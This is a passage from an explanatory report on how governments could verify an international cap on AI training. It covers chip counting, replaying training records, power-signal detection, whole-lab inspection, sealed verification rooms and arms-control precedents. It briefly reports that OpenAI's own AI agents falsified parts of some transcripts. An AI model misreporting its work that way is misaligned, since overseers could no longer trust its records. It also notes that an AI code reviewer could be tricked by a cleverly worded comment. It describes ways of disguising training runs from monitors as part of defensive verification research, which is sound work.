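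Satellites and electricity records would therefore help to enforce a high cap but do little for a low one. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes nearly 100,000 chips to finish in a month, and that many would be hard to conceal at one site. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes fewer than 1,000 chips in the same time, far too few for satellites to detect reliably. Chips are also becoming more efficient, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work they do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of 100,000 H100s within five years.

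Dividing even a large training run among several sites could hide it. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 chips spread over 20 sites, and suggest that a government determined to cheat could accept an extra cost of 30%. Large single sites are also less certain to be found if they are deliberately concealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement.

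### Checking what declared chips do

#### Counting and accounting

Inspectors can already enter a data centre, count the chips and check their serial numbers. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips and moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Each serial number chosen at random has a 1% chance of belonging to a missing chip, so 300 checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. Cameras could monitor the chips between visits.

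Because even a correct count of the chips does not show what they are doing, operators would also have to log every job. Inspectors could then add up the hours and see whether enough computing time was unaccounted for to allow a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Inspectors could also compare the log with power measurements and ask why a job took longer or used more electricity than it should.

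A small gap in inspectors' accounting could hide a training run in a large data centre. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work of 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% would equal the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in six days. To make such a run take a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 80 chips' worth of work, or 99.92% of the total. Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect breaches that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips would complete about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, so the system could work as intended and still miss a run slightly above MIRI's ceiling.

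#### Repeating samples of declared work

Inspectors could test a training log by repeating some of the training it describes. The operator would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose an interval at random, start from the saved weights, repeat the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. If 1% of the intervals were falsely recorded and a repeat always exposed a false one, 300 repeats would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

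However, repeating the computation may not always expose a false record. Honest runs can differ slightly, so inspectors would have to accept an approximate match, and a skilled operator might produce records that passed without doing the training they describe. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that replaying saved copies takes little computation but gives statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. Cryptographic proof would make it practically impossible to pass off a false record, but it still takes a great deal of computation.

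Repeating declared work cannot reveal a job that the operator left out of the log, so inspectors would still need compute accounting. They would also need a computing site that both sides trusted with the model weights, which does not yet exist.

#### Monitors and limits on network links

Devices on a data centre's cables could record the data that enter and leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes storing a timestamp and a hash of all this traffic. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data are altered. If inspectors later asked about a job, the operator would have to produce data that match the stored hashes. This would make it much harder for the operator to invent a false account of the job afterwards, but the method applies only to data centres that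 inspectors know about.

Monitors between individual chips would reveal more than monitors at the edge of a data centre, but Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the centre's fastest hardware to fit them.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using the network to limit training instead of only recording it. When many groups of chips train one model, they must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while groups that only answer users' questions exchange little more than text. A strict limit on how fast data can pass between groups would therefore slow training far more than it would slow ordinary use.

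Scher and Thiergart work out an example using Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each group of 128 H100s must send about 810 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds during training, or 131 gigabytes a second. A group answering questions needs only about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less. Research on training across distant sites suggests that developers could shrink the corrections by a factor of 10,000, but they would still need to send 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart want to slow even this more efficient training about 100-fold, which a limit of 125 kilobytes a second would do while leaving enough capacity for text.

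The limit would make the connection so slow that loading Llama's weights would take 75 days, so inspectors would occasionally have to permit faster transfers. Models that produce images or video might not work at all. The limit would also do little to slow the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates answers, since this looks like ordinary use. Even so, Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need something soon. They think it could be ready in less than two years, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code.

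#### Power signals

During training, the chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, so the data centre's electricity use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern. In their simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could attach it to an existing supply cable.

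They then tried eight ways of disguising a run, and only one defeated the method. In its strongest form, this disguise hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, it also raised the compute needed for a given result by 93% to 267%. A cheat would therefore need roughly two to four times as much compute, far short of the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. The method is therefore mainly useful for detecting hidden training rather than slowing it.

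The day-long test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors monitoring 1,000 data centres would have about one false alarm to check each day. Other computing jobs with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm. Where a treaty allows smaller training runs, a meter can show that a site is training something but not whether the run is within the limit.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, but other trials in 2026 examined the chips more closely. Gargiulo and Kulp reportedly separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, using a very fast probe on a chip's power cables. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% using the chips' own readings about themselves, but their accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest work once it was disguised. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used measurements from a real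 chip, an Nvidia H200. Treaty inspectors would need to know how such sensors perform across a whole data centre when a well-funded state is trying to fool them.

#### Records made by the chips themselves

A chip could sign a certificate for each job, listing the code and data it used. If the chip always ran software that inspectors had approved, the operator could not simply delete an inconvenient record. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any, because other devices have to infer the chip's activity from outside.

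Parts of the technology already exist. Nvidia and other companies sell chips with "confidential computing", which lets people run an agreed test on private data without seeing it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

Chips are much easier to protect against a curious customer than against a government that owns them and can take them apart. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies' hardware. If the security of today's chips proved too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart estimate that approved security devices beside the chips would take one to three years to introduce, compared with two to five for new chips.

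### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal a hidden site, a divided training run or a false log, and governments can question them without waiting for new technology. Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet regularly with inspectors and see some of their employer's declarations. Employees could then report a false declaration without knowing about the whole scheme. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them.

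A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a secret project has an independent 1% chance each year of telling an inspector. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Real chances would depend on loyalty, fear and surveillance, and colleagues might all stay silent for the same reason. Scher foresees this problem if AI takes over most of the research, leaving fewer people who could report a project.

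Whistleblowers and intelligence reports are most useful when they identify a building for inspectors to visit, because inspectors still need evidence to confirm a tip. An employee may know that a prohibited run exists but not where the chips are, and a government may refuse to explain how it obtained a secret report.

### Where the three reports disagree

| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues |
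|---|---|---|---|
| Could states verify rules on data centres now? | Partly, mainly through people | Probably for many agreements, if inspectors had extensive access | No |
| How far can states rely on people? | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence form three of the six layers | They are likely to be effective alongside inspections | They can support an agreement but are less suited to carrying it alone |
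| How soon could devices outside the chips be ready? | After substantial research, and perhaps the production of millions of sensors | One to three years for secure devices beside the chips | Perhaps several months for some devices, but a few years for the whole system |
| How small a site matters? | Thousands of chips | Around 5,000 chips, because such sites could combine | Small data centres as well as large ones |

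Researchers disagree about what is possible now mostly because they make different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are frightened enough to admit inspectors, who can count chips and read code until better technology arrives. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and insist on protecting it. Governments could begin rough checks in less than a year if they accepted intrusive visits. Otherwise, they would have to wait for the technology.

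Waiting for a verification system would be risky. Harack and colleagues write of "a few years", but they assume five years of serious effort when they summarize what states could eventually verify. Meanwhile, better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous training run, so the finished system might check for runs larger than the ones that had become dangerous.

The effort had also barely begun when the three reports appeared. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices that would monitor chips from outside. They found little or no work on most of the technical problems they listed. The 2026 experiments have begun to fill that gap, especially for power signals, but have not yet produced a system that a government could install.

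More capable AI could make a hidden training run even harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart note that the most serious kind of attack security planners consider is an operation equal to 1,000 skilled people with a budget of up to $1 billion. With AI systems as able as human experts, a state might use the equivalent of 100,000 people to defeat the inspectors' devices. Inspectors could use AI too, but they could not quickly replace a flawed chip or sensor in thousands of buildings. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design checks today that would withstand a superintelligence. The methods in all three reports are therefore better suited to preventing a superintelligence than to controlling what states do after someone has built one.

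### How soon must inspectors find a breach?

The International Atomic Energy Agency bases the timing of its inspections on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. No such deadline exists for AI, and a suitable one would depend on the treaty's limit on training and on how many chips the violator controlled.

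| Chips used | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A power meter that needs a day to expose a disguised run would be fast enough for every case in the table except 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which would finish in less than a day. The alarm would then have to be investigated, and MIRI's agreement allows one day for access and five for an explanation. If both sides used all that time, the explanation would end a week after the run began. By then, a 1,000-chip cluster would have done about a quarter of the work needed to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a 10,000-chip cluster would have passed that ceiling several days earlier.

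A low cap leaves inspectors very little time to stop a prohibited run at a large declared data centre. They could not count on interrupting the run, so they would have to prevent it from starting by approving jobs in advance or limiting the network. With a cap of 10^26, they would have weeks, but developers could legally build far more capable models. A hidden site is harder to police under either cap because no meter is attached to it, and a whistleblower might come forward only after the run has ended.

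Whether late discovery is useful depends on what a government fears. If it mainly fears falling behind a rival, it may be able to tolerate discovering a run a few months late, as long as the rival's advantage is not yet decisive. The prospect of being found out might also deter some states from cheating. If the government fears that a single training run could produce a superintelligence, finding the run afterwards may be useless, since the weights would already exist and someone could have copied them.

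Harack and colleagues raise the possibility that governments will accept verification only if it lags behind the work it examines, so that any secrets inspectors learn are already out of date. A six-month delay might make a military laboratory willing to open its logs, but it would also give the laboratory six months to use a prohibited model before anyone looked.

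## Whether foreign inspectors could do their work without taking secrets

An inspector who reads a laboratory's logs early enough to stop a prohibited training run will also see secrets that are still worth stealing. A domestic evaluator invited by the company, such as METR at Anthropic, would ruin its reputation by leaking them, but a rival government might reward its inspector for doing so.

One approach is to let inspectors see almost everything and accept the leaks. This could start soon, but governments would have to give up a great deal. Another is to build rules and machines that show inspectors only whether the developer complied. This would protect more secrets, but most of those rules and machines don't exist yet.

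### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) gives the fullest account of the open approach, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier developers. They could walk through offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question staff. They would also have read-only access to all company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

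Much of this material already exists. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and routinely save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Nobody could read it all, so inspectors might have AI agents search it and flag anything suspicious. The agents would make mistakes. METR's investigators at OpenAI used AI agents in the same way and found them often unreliable.

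Inspectors with this much access could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips or measuring power use. To stop AI from doing AI research on its own, they could identify the jobs using the most compute and check whether each was meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long agents work without a person, track how much compute the company uses to run its own models internally, and confirm that only people start training runs or approve deployments.

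Inspectors could also enforce limits on post-training. They would test a model before and after, and block its deployment if it had improved too much. They could read the training data to see which abilities the developer was trying to improve, then allow work on medicine or resistance to jailbreaks and forbid the rest. Some cases would be hard to classify. AI Frontiers would permit training on formally verified code (programs with a mathematical proof of correctness), but that training might also make a model better at programming in general. Inspectors who can read the team's messages might learn which result the team wanted.

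### Do the secrets leak anyway?

The proposal depends on the claim that inspectors would take little that spies don't already have. AI Frontiers points out that employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. Governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware before it reaches the data centre.

Harack and colleagues write that this argument would fully succeed if intelligence agencies had already discovered everything an inspector might learn by accident, because inspection would then expose no new secrets. But they present this as hypothetical, and they doubt that spying could provide reliable, continuing access to the details of all the computing in a rival's data centres.

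The claim that intelligence agencies already have companies' secrets would also undermine the case for inspections if it were fully true. An agency that already had a company's messages, code and chip records would know whether the company was complying and wouldn't need inspectors. The claim is more plausible if it covers only training methods. These spread more easily than a complete record of everything a company is running, because an engineer can explain a new method in a few sentences.

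Even if most methods leak, inspection would reveal more than leaks do. Stolen information is incomplete and may be false, whereas an inspector can ask the person who wrote the code to explain it. American companies would lose more than Chinese ones because, by Amodei's estimate, the American companies are six to twelve months ahead. Inspectors would also learn how each company guards its weights and which systems it depends on most, which would help a government planning sabotage if the agreement collapsed.

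Companies behave as if they still have secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report on its research. No one has publicly measured how much a rival state already knows about any frontier developer, so AI Frontiers is asking governments to risk a great deal on a guess. A slowdown would lower the stakes somewhat, because a method for training larger models is worth less to a country that has agreed not to train them, but the method would regain its value when the agreement ended.

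### How caution about secrets creates more demands for access

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size before it begins. To check a declared run, a monitor might ask how many chips the developer used, how it connected them, how busy they were and what passed over the network. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise computing in a crisis, where its bottlenecks were and which buildings housed national security work.

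A government that feared spying by inspectors would hand over less data, leaving the other government less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the treaty would then cite the uncertainty and demand more access, which would make the first government more afraid of spying. Daley argues that improving one part of verification can therefore make another part worse.

Better software doesn't necessarily protect secrets, because a program that can find a prohibited run in a set of records can also find other things in them. A series of harmless-looking totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected country also has to worry about what future software will extract from data it has already handed over.

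Daley proposes to slow this cycle by requiring monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that they can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected country can check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore everything else is not enough. Before governments adopted a system, a technical body would test how much it leaked when someone asked it many questions or combined its answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state.

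#### Three inspections or seven

Even with filtering, governments would have to agree on how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

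Scientists couldn't settle by calculation whether to accept three or seven inspections a year. If 100 suspicious tremors occurred in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors picked which ones to visit at random, they would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one test with three visits and about a 31% chance with seven. Someone who thought a 14% risk would deter Moscow could accept three visits, while someone who thought five undetected tests would be a disaster could reasonably reject even seven.

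Daley concludes that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement, which evidence can inform but not settle. He adds that opponents can exploit honest uncertainty. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of the test ban assumed that this would be easy. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that the treaty was worthless. To make this harder, Daley wants both sides to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, and then have independent teams repeat the tests and publish their margins of error.

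The cycle is plausible, but rival states have sometimes stopped it. They did so at a Soviet missile factory, where they had to measure something much simpler than a training run.

### What inspectors counted at Votkinsk and in the chemical industry

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. The factory at Votkinsk that had assembled it was still making the SS-25, which was legal and had a very similar first stage, so the Americans had to make sure that no banned missiles left the factory among the legal ones.

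The INF Treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could patrol the perimeter and watch the gates but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, Americans checked railcars large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan measured the missile's second stage through its canister, to distinguish the banned SS-20, whose second stage was 2.87 metres long, from the permitted SS-25, whose second stage was 3.07 metres long. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened to look inside. Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, stopped and measured vehicles leaving a plant that had made rocket motors.

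CargoScan nearly set off the cycle that Daley describes. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed over whether the machine was ready for use, and a missile left the site during the dispute. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, calls this a rare low point for the treaty. The two sides settled the dispute within weeks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they agreed on technical changes that met Soviet concerns without making the machine less effective. A machine that measures length and diameter is easy to filter because both sides know it needs to produce only those two numbers.

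AI Frontiers cites American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases as a precedent for whole-lab inspection. Those inspectors went inside, but they counted finished weapons. At the Votkinsk missile plant, where inspectors could have learned how to build a missile, the Soviet Union kept the Americans at the gate. Whole-lab inspection would let foreign inspectors into the equivalent of the plant's assembly hall and design office.

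The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses an international staff of about 100 inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They measured and watched the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which ended in 2023. They still visit industrial plants to check for prohibited production, and can interview the people who work there. Members can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The convention gives the host no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

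#### Rival inspectors or an international staff

Two teams from a research event at Uppsala University examined 99 inspection arrangements in arms treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that in treaties between two countries, 58 of 61 arrangements had the parties inspect each other. In treaties with more parties, about half used an international body. These bodies were also responsible for 9 of the 13 arrangements for investigating a suspected breach.

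The figures describe what treaties provided for, not how well those provisions worked. The difference can be large, as with the chemical convention's challenge inspections, which have gone unused. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say that countries tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected country has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

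An agreement between the United States and China would probably begin with each inspecting the other, since neither would want to rely on someone else's judgement. An international staff would suit a wider treaty, and other countries would find its conclusions harder to dismiss as hostile. But it would let people from many more countries see the secrets, and AI companies could try to hire the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer working on frontier AI.

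The world also has less practice at inspection than it once had. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent inspection in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

#### Why software is harder

An inspector of AI training has to judge what the work is for or what the resulting model can do, and neither can be measured the way a missile can. A banned missile had to leave Votkinsk by rail and differed in length from a legal one, whereas a model can leave a laboratory through a cable, and prohibited weights are stored in the same kind of file as permitted ones. The equipment is also harder to judge than sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, because the same chips can train a medical model and a cyberweapon. Help Net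 Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this difficulty with INF inspections, where detectors distinguished the banned missile from the legal one by the neutrons they gave off.

AI secrets are also easier to carry away than a chemical plant's. A researcher who reads one page of code may remember an idea that saves a competitor months, while someone who watches a chemical plant for a week can't take home the equipment or the years of experience needed to run it. Inspection rules for AI would also go out of date quickly. The chemical convention's procedures date from 1997 and mostly still work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

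### Ways to show an inspector less

#### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors see what they need to judge compliance, and agreed rules let the host shield the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers before a challenge inspection. This works in a chemical plant because inspectors can still take a sample from a pipe, but logging off the computers in an AI laboratory would hide nearly everything they came to see.

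The shielding would therefore have to happen inside the computers. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations. A human inspector might learn that a program contained a new training algorithm, but not how the algorithm worked. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read all the code, and that the developer could not trick it with a cleverly worded comment in the code. Scher also suggests that an official from a researcher's own country could sit in on interviews to discourage improper questions, though the official's presence would also discourage some honest answers.

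Governments can make managed access easier before they sign an agreement. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites and from data centres used for other work, so that inspectors don't see unrelated secrets, such as a missile programme.

Human inspectors remain the weak point because their memories can't be wiped like a computer's. Harack and colleagues suggest barring inspectors who have seen sensitive material from working for any government or major AI company for several years. In the most extreme version, inspectors would live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think isolation would be unworkable in most cases but might be worth keeping as an option for a dispute that could otherwise end the treaty.

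#### A data centre that both sides trust

Computers could do the inspecting instead of people. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for this, probably in a country allied with neither side, which both governments would inspect, guard and monitor. Nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed, and either government could wipe the centre's memory in an emergency.

During training, the developer would give the other side hashes of its records. Later it would bring the records themselves to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the hashes, run the agreed checks and release only the results. Inspectors could also keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

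Some of the parts are commercially available, including chips with confidential computing, which can run an agreed test on private data without revealing the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by a country like the United States or China. The neutral data centre would need much stronger protection, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution.

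In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to do without a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could share, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, each government brings its own computers into a sealed room at the developer's data centre. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, copy every signal so that both sides see exactly what goes in and out. The two sets of computers examine the same records separately, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

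Because the room is on the developer's premises, secret data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install. But the paper is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and its worked example covers a single request sent to a finished model. Training would be harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data with each other.

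#### Proofs that reveal only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that it had followed a rule, and an inspector could check the proof without entering the building or trusting the developer's chips.

Such proofs can already cover training in principle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that prove each update to a model used the declared data and weights, then combine these proofs into a single certificate for the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system for fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. The system hides the training examples and calculations, and reveals hashes, totals and whether the developer followed the policy.

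The computation these methods require still limits their use, and in 2025 Harack and colleagues thought them impractical at large scale. A kind that needs less computation shows only that the finished model reaches a certain score on inputs the auditor chooses. Because it checks only the finished model, the computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but it also can't show whether the run was too long.

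Other methods use less computing but provide less certainty. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee of auditors repeat selected training steps, but does not cover attacks on the optimiser state, the running record that the software uses to adjust the weights at the next step. *Training Witnesses* (2026) produces a record of training that anyone can check with little computing and little loss of privacy. But it assumes that the developer can't alter the program that makes the record, and a government that owns the machines would attack that program.

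| Method | What the inspecting state learns | How it could fail | How near it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Almost everything | Inspectors pass on secrets | Governments could start without new technology |
| Managed access | Whatever the rules allow | The host hides a breach along with its secrets | Visits could start soon; AI code reviewers need testing |
| Neutral data centre or sealed room | A verdict | Someone defeats the hardware or the checks | Nobody has built one for a treaty |
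| Zero-knowledge proof | A verdict | The developer leaves some work out of the proof | Possible for some fine-tuning; too costly for the largest runs |

### Checking one run without learning the method

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese developer says it has used 8 × 10^23 and wants to keep its network design, data and training method secret. American inspectors know that the developer ran 1,000 H100s for 23 days, or about 2 million seconds.

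Inspectors can begin by checking how many chips a developer used and for how long, which reveals almost nothing. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 1,000 of them could do up to 2 × 10^24 operations in about 23 days. That is twice the limit of 10^24, so the developer might have broken it. If the developer had used fewer than 500 chips over the same period, it could not have broken the limit by any method, and the inspectors could stop there. A developer with a very valuable secret might choose to train on a smaller cluster to avoid further inspection.

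Here the inspectors need more. During the run, the developer saved the weights every 33 minutes, dividing the run into 1,000 intervals, and sent the inspectors a hash of each saved copy and of its code and data. The inspectors now choose 20 intervals at random. In a sealed room like Cankaya's, each side's computers load the records for those intervals, check them against the hashes and repeat the training. They count the operations and confirm that the resulting weights match the recorded ones. With 100 chips, this takes less than five days.

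Checking 20 intervals is enough because a developer that exceeded the limit would have had to falsify many of the 1,000 intervals. It would have had to hide at least 2 × 10^23 operations in total. The chips could have done 2 × 10^21 operations in each interval, and the developer declared 8 × 10^20, so it could have hidden at most 1.2 × 10^21 per interval. It would therefore have had to falsify at least 167 intervals. A random sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one of those.

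That figure assumes that checking a false interval in the room will reveal that it is false, which is the hardest part. The developer might have recorded its declared work correctly and run a second, secret job on the same chips. One way to check for this in the room is to calculate how long the declared work should have taken. If it needed only 20 of the 33 minutes, the other 13 are unexplained. But 1,000 chips spend more time waiting for one another than 100 do, so the developer could attribute the extra minutes to waiting. The two governments would have to agree beforehand how much unexplained time to tolerate, just as they would have to choose between three inspections and seven.

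The total would also be wrong if the first saved weights came from an earlier, undeclared run, even if the developer reported every interval honestly. The developer should therefore start from random numbers generated by a method that both sides know, so that they can be reproduced in the room. The check would still miss help from a stronger model whose outputs were in the training data.

At the end, the room releases a single yes-or-no answer for the whole run, but inspectors could learn more if they were allowed to ask again. By asking whether the total was below 9 × 10^23, then 8.5 × 10^23 and so on, they could use ten answers to narrow it down to about one part in a thousand. The treaty would therefore have to fix the question in advance. A deliberate malfunction could also pass information, because the other side learns something when an answer is withheld. Cankaya would limit how many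 faults each side may have before an investigation begins.

This case is easier than most because the rule concerns a number. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would also have to check that a run of this size used only approved techniques. Whole-lab inspectors could enforce finer rules, such as ones that depend on whether an experiment is meant to improve capabilities, but these are harder still to reduce to a yes-or-no question. Governments may be able to keep a training method secret while enforcing a cap, but they would probably have to reveal much more of it to enforce limits on research.

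### Export controls, visas and classified work

Even a well-designed inspection could be illegal under current law. The United States treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. An American developer might therefore need an export licence to let a Chinese inspector read its code. China restricts the export of some algorithms, and its counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. Each country would have to exempt inspectors by law and specify what they could take home in their notes.

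Inspectors also have to get into the country. For some INF inspections, the visiting side sent the inspectors' names and a flight plan ahead, then named the site between 4 and 48 hours after landing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A similar arrangement would suit routine visits to AI developers but could be too slow for an emergency. Inspectors could not get access within 24 hours, as the MIRI agreement promises, if they had to apply for visas first. Governments could agree on a list of inspectors and give them long-term visas. Each government would want to reject suspected spies, but might also reject the inspectors most likely to find violations.

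Classified work is the largest legal gap. A government could move a prohibited training run into a military data centre if the treaty exempted such sites, but covering them would let foreign inspectors into places that most of the host's own citizens can't enter. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, then the owner would move it to a secret location, where it would keep reporting what the chips were doing. They call this highly speculative, and warn that an inspecting state might locate a container by causing a small earthquake and timing when the container's sensors registered the shock.

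Governments may also keep a legal way to refuse inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let members refuse a challenge inspection, but the American law implementing it lets the president deny one that may threaten national security. Congress would probably want the same power over AI inspections, and China would then want it too.

### Knowing that the access was complete

A developer can easily prove that a project exists by showing it to inspectors, but it can't show them that it has no others. Even after reading a million messages, inspectors wouldn't know whether there were more. Harack and colleagues suggest starting from something with a known total, such as a company's computing power. The more of that computing power inspectors can account for, the less remains for a hidden project at the sites they know about.

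Inspectors would have no such total for messages and code, so they would have to look for gaps. They could start from something the company doesn't control, such as a jump in electricity use at two in the morning, and ask for the job that caused it, the code it ran and the messages in which someone requested it. If the company's records were complete, all of these should exist and agree. Inspectors could also check the payroll for employees whose messages they can't see. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no prohibited research is under way, so that more people would have to lie to keep a project secret.

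Hashes of network traffic make it harder to delete or alter records later without detection. In Cankaya's system, a developer that can't produce the original data behind a hash fails the check, whatever the missing data contained. But hashes can't be used to check whether a record was true when it was written, and METR found that OpenAI's own agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

A treaty must also say how to treat evidence that inspectors are denied. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a breach, as it can in nuclear inspections. Without such a rule, a developer could hide a violation by withholding the evidence and facing only a complaint about paperwork. But a strict rule can mislead. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him,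 and that foreign governments would use the information to attack him. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but they found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

An AI developer could be in the same position, with a lawful secret it badly wanted to protect and a gap in its records that looked like cheating. Cankaya wants governments to agree in advance on steps that gradually reveal more until they can tell an error from a deliberate violation. The last step would probably have to be letting someone from the rival state read the records, so a government that signed the treaty would need to decide beforehand which secrets it would give up to prove its innocence.

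## Whether rival states would join and comply

A government will let inspectors see its secrets only if it expects to do better under a treaty than without one. The United States and China might both be safer if neither raced to build more capable AI, but each might do best if it raced while the other held back.

### When does racing pay?

Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a number for each side. In the illustrative pairs below, the first number is how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China.

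| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

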